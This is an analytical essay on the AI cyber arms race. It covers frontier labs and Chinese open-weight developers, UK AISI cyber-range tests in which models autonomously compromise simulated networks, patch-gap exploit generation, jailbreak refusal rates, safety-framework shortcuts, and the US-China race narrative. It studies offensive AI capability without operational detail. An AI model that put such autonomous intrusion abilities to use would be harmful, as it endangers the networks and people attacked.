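# The AI Cyber Arms Race: Competition Between Developers and States, the Rhetoric Around It, and Its Effect on Safety

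## The competitors and what their models can do in cyber operations

The phrase "AI cyber arms race" covers two overlapping contests. A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments increasingly treat those models' hacking ability as a strategic asset. Executives, officials and journalists use the phrase freely, but not everyone accepts that it fits. People also disagree about the claim, often made alongside it, that developers who fear falling behind will cut back on safety testing and safeguards.

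### Developers and states

Three American companies lead the field. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Companies that train models at or near the highest current capability are called frontier developers, or labs for short. The gaps between the three are small. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The research group Epoch AI calculates the index from many separate tests. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to that month's *Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

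Customers use these companies' leading models through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, block requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai (the GLM models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek. They compete with much less hardware; by Bogaart and colleagues' figures, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a policy analysis from spring 2026, attributes the Chinese companies' speed in catching up partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

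States take part as attackers, defenders and regulators. As attackers, they can use the same commercial products as everyone else. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. According to Just Security, the hackers' tools were fairly unsophisticated and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The British government is trying out frontier models to protect its own networks, and describes this work in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with several developers to test models before release, but Just Security noted that the US government had largely left the choice of safeguards to the companies.

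One government can hold all these roles, and they conflict. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public on defence, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. An intelligence service may prefer that a flaw in widely used software stay unpatched, while hospitals in its own country need it fixed.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. A flaw does no harm until someone develops an exploit, a program or method that uses it to break into a system. The maker can fix the flaw by releasing an update called a patch, which protects only the people who install it. According to Just Security, installation has typically lagged release by weeks or months. This delay was tolerable because attackers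 had exploited only 5 to 6% of known vulnerabilities, and building an exploit took skilled people a lot of time.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating them as one. Both help defenders. A company can search its own code for the flaws an intruder would look for, and a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves engineers from chasing false alarms. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) in under three weeks. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks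 in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

The gains for defenders have limits. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, along with four false positives. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code, so there may have been little left to find.

The same AI skill can help attackers and defenders unequally. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Publishing a security fix can also alert attackers to a flaw before users receive the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model used Firefox security fixes that were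 public but had not yet shipped to produce working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What the strongest models can do

The best public evidence on capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Much of its testing uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

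The institute had spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for the model to discover, this one had no deliberate way in and followed many recommended defensive practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

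Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical figures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zorz also lists the conditions, several of which made the task easier than a real attack:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.
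- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, with access to internal systems that they should have had to earn.
- One of Windows' own protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
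- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important limitation. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed, and a competent security team might have stopped many of these runs. The setup error also makes the absolute result less reliable, but it matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same head start and made no progress. On the other hand, the results may understate what the models can do, since AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve performance. Overall, the two models seem able to take over a well-configured network that nobody is defending, for less than an expert would earn in a day doing the same work.

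The institute's results were far more modest eight months earlier, in April, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later round of testing produced 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and 3 in 10 on a simulated industrial control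 system that no model had beaten before.

Other measurements also show unusually large jumps in 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. The testing company Irregular, working with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

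None of this shows that OpenAI is clearly ahead. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other labs' models later. On Epoch AI's cyber index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 171. The labs were also close in the spring, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

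### How far behind the open-weight models are

If only two or three companies could build such models, their safeguards would determine who could use the models' cyber capabilities. Open-weight models limit how long that control lasts. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares the best open-weight model with closed ones on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

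AISI used a different method and reached a similar figure. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI said the gap had "broadly held". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

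Open-weight models seem to lag less in general ability than in cyber skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The general and cyber estimates use different tests, and Barry's comparison came before Kimi's weights were public, so the difference between the estimates may have little to do with cyber skill itself.

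The lag gives defenders time to prepare. While the strongest models remain closed, organisations with access can find and patch flaws before others get the same ability without the same controls. Once a model's weights are released, users can strip away its safeguards and no one can recall the copies. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model also made less progress. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has reported "a marked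 rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and partly blames cheap open models.

A developer that keeps a dangerous model from the public can expect something comparable to be freely available within about half a year. If the pattern holds, an open-weight model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, would appear around the middle of 2027. But that may not happen, since AISI warned in July that past gaps do not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the largest jumps. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes from the short lag that restricting access is already futile. That seems too strong, given how many flaws software makers can now fix in a single month. For developers, though, three extra months of testing would use up half of a six-month lead.

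### Safety frameworks and safety shortcuts

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which state in advance which dangers they will test for and which safeguards each level of danger requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level for cybersecurity and a Critical level above it. A model counts as Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and said before Astra's release that it could not rule out Critical. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models.

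Models with higher ratings are supposed to have stronger safeguards. Jailbreaks are attempts to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also sets tighter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk.

Written commitments of this kind make it possible to say what cutting corners would mean. A safety shortcut, in the sense used from here on, has to pass three tests:

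1. **A prior promise or judgement.** The developer had promised a test, safeguard or delay, or had itself judged it necessary. A published framework is the easiest evidence, but an internal recommendation would also do.
2. **A reduction.** The developer then dropped the measure or did less of it. Rewriting a policy so that it demands less is a reduction, even if the developer keeps to the new wording.
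3. **A motive of speed or position.** The developer did so to save time or to keep its place against rivals. Retiring a test because every new model passes it would not count.

Switching off safeguards for AISI's evaluation, for example, was not a shortcut, because it did not weaken the protections on the public product. The release of GLM-5.2 was not one either, unless Z.ai had promised or privately decided that the model should refuse offensive tasks. The definition therefore makes a company that promises nothing much harder to fault, however dangerous its model, than one that publishes detailed commitments and can be caught breaking them. The motive test is the hardest to apply in practice, because outsiders rarely know why a company changed its plans. A cut to safeguards days after a rival's launch suggests competitive pressure, but confirming it takes internal documents or testimony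 from staff.

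## What an arms race is, and whether this is one

In international relations, an arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up its military capability largely in response to the other's build-up. *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (Craig and Valeriano, 2016) uses a 1971 definition by the strategist Colin Gray. Under that definition, a competition is an arms race only if the rivals see each other as adversaries, add to or improve their armaments "at a rapid rate", and plan their forces around what the other side has done and might do.

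Researchers have defined "unusually fast" numerically. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, who considered 4 to 5% annual growth in military spending normal, after inflation, and looked for rates above 10%. He also excluded build-ups with purely domestic causes. Other studies look for 8% annual growth in spending or personnel for three consecutive years. However, budgets may not reveal a race to improve the quality of weapons, because a better weapon may cost no more than the one it replaces.

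Several other kinds of competition are also called arms races. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers. *AI and Arms Races*, by the think tank CEPA, points out that the leading AI companies work for profit, so revenue and market share are the best measures of who is ahead. An innovation race is a contest to do something first, such as landing on the Moon. It ends when somebody succeeds, whereas an arms race has no set end point.

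The contest between attackers and defenders is different again, because the two sides build different things. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls such races asymmetric and gives the example of castle design against siege equipment. Biologists use "arms race" in much the same way for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other.

### The security dilemma

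Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Political scientists explain this with the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines as a situation where many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy large enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat. They often overlooked that German colonies and shipping were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

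Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If states can tell the weapons apart, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. To judge which side has the advantage, Jervis asked whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attack. If it takes less, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the build-up eventually stops.

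Cyber operations are often thought to favour attackers and to make offence hard to distinguish from defence. Defenders have to close every hole in every network, while an attacker needs only one way in. Burgers and Robinson, in *Keep Dreaming*, describe an increasingly common claim that offensive tactics are the best form of defence, which leads states to build offensive tools for protection. Frontier models make offence and defence even harder to tell apart, because the same skill serves both. Whether attackers do have the advantage is disputed, but the belief that they do is enough to drive a build-up.

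Political scientists have two main explanations for conflict between rivals like these. In the spiral explanation, both sides are mostly frightened. Each reads the other's precautions as hostility and responds with threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence explanation, at least one side wants to gain at the other's expense and doubts that anyone will resist. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, both explanations rest on misperception, and the remedy for one often makes the other worse. Concessions may calm a frightened rival but encourage a greedy one. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) applies this distinction to American policy on China and Russia. It says that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state poses the security dilemma, which has no such simple answer.

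*When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser, 2004) argues that arming is sometimes a state's best option, even at the risk of war. The dangerous races are those in which a state arms when its situation does not call for it and ends up less secure.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, turned this pattern of action and reaction into two equations:

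dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms ky and lx are each country's reaction to the other's arms. Richardson called the terms with a and b "fatigue". The more arms a country already has, the more their cost holds it back. The constants g and h are "grievances", which push a country to arm regardless of what its rival does.

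Suppose the two sides are identical, with a = 1, g = 1 and k = 0.5, and measure time in years. The levels stop changing when 0.5x − x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 2. Below 2 both sides build, and above it both cut back. Now raise k to 1.2, so that each side's fear of its rival outweighs its own costs. The rate of change becomes 0.2x + 1, which is positive at every level of arms, so both sides keep building and the growth speeds up. Starting from nothing, each side's level would be:

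| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

When the two sides differ, their weapons levels settle if ab is greater than kl. Because k and l are multiplied together, one calm country can be enough to stop a runaway race. If one side reacts strongly (1.2) and the other mildly (0.5), with everything else as before, the product is 0.6. That is below 1, so the levels settle, at 5.5 for the side that reacts strongly and 3.75 for the calm one. Both have more weapons than two calm countries would, and the calm side has to accept having fewer than the other.

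Slow reactions can destabilize even a stable pair of countries. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a time lag for intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory construction. By its formula, the example that settled at 2 stays stable only if the lag is shorter than about 1.05 years. With a longer lag, the two sides keep overshooting and the swings get wider.

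For the model to apply to cyber operations, x would have to cover the working exploits a state holds, along with the people and AI models that can produce more. The reaction term would be how much a government expands its programme when it learns of a rival's. Grievance would include reasons for hacking unrelated to the rival's arsenal, such as tracking terrorists or stealing trade secrets. Fatigue would include spending on salaries and servers, and the loss of exploits that stop working when software makers fix the flaws they rely on.

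AI could raise or lower that last term. Faster patching raises a by destroying exploits sooner, while cheaper exploit development lowers it. In the stable example, cutting a from 1 to 0.4 on both sides would set off runaway growth with no increase in fear. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this model a race could start because weapons became cheaper, even if relations between the two countries had not changed.

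The model has a mediocre record of describing real countries. Richardson thought it fitted the spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, but Smith reports that later studies found only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most until the pattern seemed to break down after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Two countries' arsenals can also grow together for unrelated reasons, or because both fear a third country, and the totals would look the same as in a race. The same problem arises with AI, because commercial demand would push American and Chinese developers forward even if neither government felt threatened.

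Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, adds that the countries in Richardson's model make no choices. Richardson knew this, and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### How cyber arsenals differ

Governments can't count each other's exploits the way the British Admiralty could count German battleships before 1914, so they have to react to guesses, leaks and past attacks. Secrecy probably lengthens the lag between one side's build-up and the other's response, and it leaves plenty of room for exaggeration. It also complicates deterrence. *The cyber arms race is accelerating* (Limnéll, 2016) argues that states increasingly need to expose some of their capabilities in order to deter others. Unlike a missile shown at a parade, an exploit may stop working once it has been demonstrated, because the software maker can patch the flaw.

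Exploits can also stop working without any action by a rival. A researcher may report the flaw an exploit uses, or the software's maker may rewrite the code for an unrelated reason. A state that wants to maintain ten working exploits therefore has to keep finding new ones, and outsiders could easily mistake this routine replacement for a build-up.

Nothing else in arms control works quite like publishing a software flaw. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) write in *ExTRUST* that states probably hold some of the same exploits. If one state reports a flaw that several are exploiting, the resulting patch makes all their exploits useless and also protects the reporting state's own hospitals and companies. Keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone exposed, including the state that found it. The standard example is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit developed by the US National Security Agency, which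 leaked in 2017 and was used in the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals.

The disarmament is not instant. Until users install the patch, publication tells attackers where to look, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox.

States hesitate to disclose exploits because each fears giving up one that only it has. Reinhold and colleagues designed a system to ease that fear. Each state would enter standardised descriptions of its exploits in encrypted form, and the computation would reveal only which entries appear in more than one stockpile. A state loses least by giving these up, since a rival already has them. The system could miss a match if two states described the same flaw differently. It would also do nothing about the exploits that only one state holds, which are the ones that state most wants to keep.

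### Evidence that states race, and the case against

Craig and Valeriano made an early attempt to test whether cyber arms races exist, using two pairs of rivals. They could not count malware, so they looked at budgets and personnel, then checked whether each side was responding to the other.

The United States and Iran are a better example of a cyber arms race. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had destroyed 984 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012, and that August an attack that Craig and Valeriano attribute to Iran wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. American officials began to call Iran a serious cyber threat. The budget of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation,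 rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total defence spending fell. Iran's published cyber security budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015.

The second pair was North and South Korea. Defectors' accounts and press reports implied that the North had twelve times as many hackers in 2015 as in 2009. After attacks from the North in 2009, South Korea created a cyber command and named the North as the reason. Craig and Valeriano, however, measured the South's build-up by the number of secure web servers per person, which mostly reflects how many websites encrypt their transactions.

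Craig and Valeriano concluded that both pairs were in cyber arms races. That seems right for Iran's side of the first pair, where the cause is obvious and the response came quickly. It is much less certain for the American side, because Cyber Command was a new organisation, and new organisations often grow fast. Craig and Valeriano also concede that Russia and China may have driven American spending as much as Iran did, or more. The figures are unreliable too. Congress was told at a hearing in 2012 that Iran had invested over $1 billion in cyber capabilities, about fifty times its published budget for 2015.

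Other writers deny that AI competition is an arms race. Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, has written that the phrase "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre agrees, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and partly because the spending is too small. An outside estimate put US military spending on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever armed forces learn to use the technology well. Scharre considers "security dilemma" a more accurate term, but still sees a real danger, since armed forces afraid of being too slow may hand over decisions to machines or skip tests.

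Much of this disagreement depends on what one measures. If an arms race requires a surge in total military spending, then AI at 1% of the budget cannot cause one, and neither can hacking. But people speak of the Anglo-German naval race because of the warships, regardless of army budgets. By that standard, a race confined to cyber weapons is possible, and it might cost very little, since a model can now build a working browser exploit for about $1,000. The comparison with electricity still fits AI in general, but it is now less apt for a model that can take over a company's network in a few hours.

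Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, raise an objection that does not depend on budgets, which is that knowledge about AI leaks to rivals, so a leader who speeds up often speeds them up too. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent lead, but not against calling the competition an arms race, since leads in arms races are usually temporary.

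They also warn that officials who talk about a race with China may cause one, because each country takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. This is the spiral explanation, which assumes that China is acting mainly out of fear. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, instead questions the incentive to race, arguing that going fast may be a bad choice even for a selfish competitor if what it is building is dangerous to its owner.

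### Four cases

Of the four situations below, only rival states' stockpiling of exploits can meet the strict definition, and it does not always meet it.

When two labs release rival cyber models within a week, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI did in April 2026, they are in a commercial race. They compete for customers, staff and prestige, and neither fears that the other will attack it. A week is far too short to train a frontier model in response, so one lab's launch can affect the timing and marketing of the other's release, but hardly what the model can do. The labs may still be supplying an arms race between governments, as rival shipyards did when they bid for battleship contracts in 1910.

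Two states that stockpile exploits are in an arms race if each is expanding its stockpile unusually fast and largely because of the other. Stockpiling alone is not enough, since an intelligence agency would collect exploits for spying even if no other country had any. The United States and Iran probably qualify in the years after Stuxnet, though the doubts already mentioned about the American side apply. The United States and China are clearly adversaries, and both have the means. But their stockpiles are secret, and outsiders cannot tell how fast they are growing or why, so "security dilemma" is the safer description. More countries may join in as AI lowers the cost. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, predicts that autonomous hacking tools will strengthen the dominant powers while helping smaller states to assert themselves.

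**Criminals compete with defenders.** This is an arms race only in the biologists' sense. A bank that improves its security threatens only thieves, much like Jervis's householder with bars on the windows, so there is no security dilemma. Criminals can also give up, which a frightened state cannot do. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models attackers who at first match a defender's rising investment, then cut back once the returns no longer justify the effort, and finally stop. In practice, many would presumably move on to a weaker victim.

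AI could change the point at which attackers give up. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI investment helps each side, using a ratio that is above 1 when the attacker gains more. Once both sides are investing, the attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect grows with the amount the defender has already spent. However, the ratio describes only the next unit of investment, and the outcome also depends on what each side pays. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies Richardson-type equations to the same contest and finds a boundary between containment and runaway growth. Its two sides follow fixed policies, so the model leaves out the attacker's choice to quit.

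**A lab's model finds flaws and the lab has them fixed.** This is closer to disarmament than to an arms race, because each installed patch disables any exploit built on that flaw, whoever holds it. The Linux kernel project's thousand patches in a single month may well have disabled exploits that several intelligence agencies were relying on. Those agencies might then pay for replacements, which would speed up the search for new flaws without leaving anyone better armed.

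The patches also do not reduce the model's ability to find new flaws. Until the known flaws are patched, the lab holds a private list of working attacks, which its own government may want to see. A foreign intelligence service cannot confirm that the lab told only the software's maker, and it has good reason to assume that the lab told its government too.

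## Where the story of a race with China comes from

People who talk about an AI race usually mean one between the United States and China. The race narrative is the claim, true or not, that AI development is a contest that one side will win and the others will lose. This narrative took hold in Washington from 2017, long before any AI model could break into a company's network. Since then Americans have used it to argue for both restricting and expanding trade with China, for military spending, and for leaving AI companies unregulated.

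### From a Chinese plan to an American one

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch.

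Technology companies soon used the argument against regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the same argument in the campaigns against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill.

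The narrative gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Its case already included hacking, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes its warning that AI was "deepening the threat posed by cyber attacks" from Russia, China and others.

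In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had worked on the commission. In 2024 a different body that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Trump administration wrote in the first line of its July 2025 AI Action Plan that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance".

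### One story, two policies

Under Biden, many officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If they were right, every month of delay for China mattered. Chips were the obvious target, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and China could not make the best ones.

Several of Trump's advisers rejected this reasoning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not close, winning becomes a matter of market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that view, selling chips to Chinese companies wins American firms customers, and blocking sales gives those companies a reason to help build a Chinese alternative. Axios'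 *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that the administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

The two administrations also differed on regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he took office in January 2025, which was also the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without any regard for whether China would do the same to its own. The Action Plan later promised fewer federal rules and faster government purchases of AI, and it discouraged state AI laws.

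Some policies continued from Biden to Trump. The AI Now Institute points out that Biden, too, wanted the government to adopt AI widely and helped the industry build data centres. Trump kept controls on the most advanced chips. But their policies on selling chips to China conflict, and officials could defend both with the same story of a race because it doesn't specify what winning would mean.

The story of a race also allows conflicting interpretations of the same event. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares American and Chinese reactions to R1, which DeepSeek trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. A US House committee treated R1 as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, treated it as evidence that the controls had failed and that self-reliance worked.

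Whether the controls slowed China down is still disputed. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, as saying the controls significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking. IT Brief UK reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was chip bans rather than money.

The controls were meant to keep advanced AI out of China, but they may also have encouraged open-weight models there, which matters for cyber security because anyone can download them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often developers copied open language-model projects in order to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The Chinese increase is small, about one extra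 copy of each project every seven weeks, and other events at the time could explain part of it. Still, it fits the idea that uncertain access to American technology made open-weight models more attractive in China.

### What the story can do without a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. In an actual race, competitors may cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict between them becomes more likely. The narrative can do similar damage even if nobody is racing. For example, a legislator who thinks China is two months behind will hesitate to vote for three months of testing, whether or not China is trying to catch up.

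*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, challenges the narrative that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in order to dominate the world. It concludes that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

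Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper calls it plausible that a leader could at some point use AI to hold on to its advantage indefinitely, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces. But Ó hÉigeartaigh treats as fiction the claim that China is already competing for such dominance.

Transformer's article, which draws on later research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, sets out the evidence about China:

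- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population.
- The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only cautiously, promising to "explore development paths".
- The government has not pooled the country's AI chips, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.
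- Chinese companies spend far less. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The strongest evidence against a secret Chinese crash programme is that there is no sign of China pooling chips on the scale required, which would be hard to hide. The planning documents are weaker evidence, since a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons might not announce it in an industrial strategy. The spending gap is also weaker evidence of what Chinese companies want, because it partly reflects chip controls and a shortage of capital. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. The evidence makes a secret crash programme unlikely, but it does not show that China would decline to start one.

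The paper's other main claim, which Arbel and Tokson share, is that the story of a race could be self-fulfilling. Liu and Widder add that this can happen within one country, when officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, which then become evidence that a race is under way. Americans who want stricter safety rules struggle against the argument that China will not follow them, and their Chinese counterparts face the same argument about America. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's new Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

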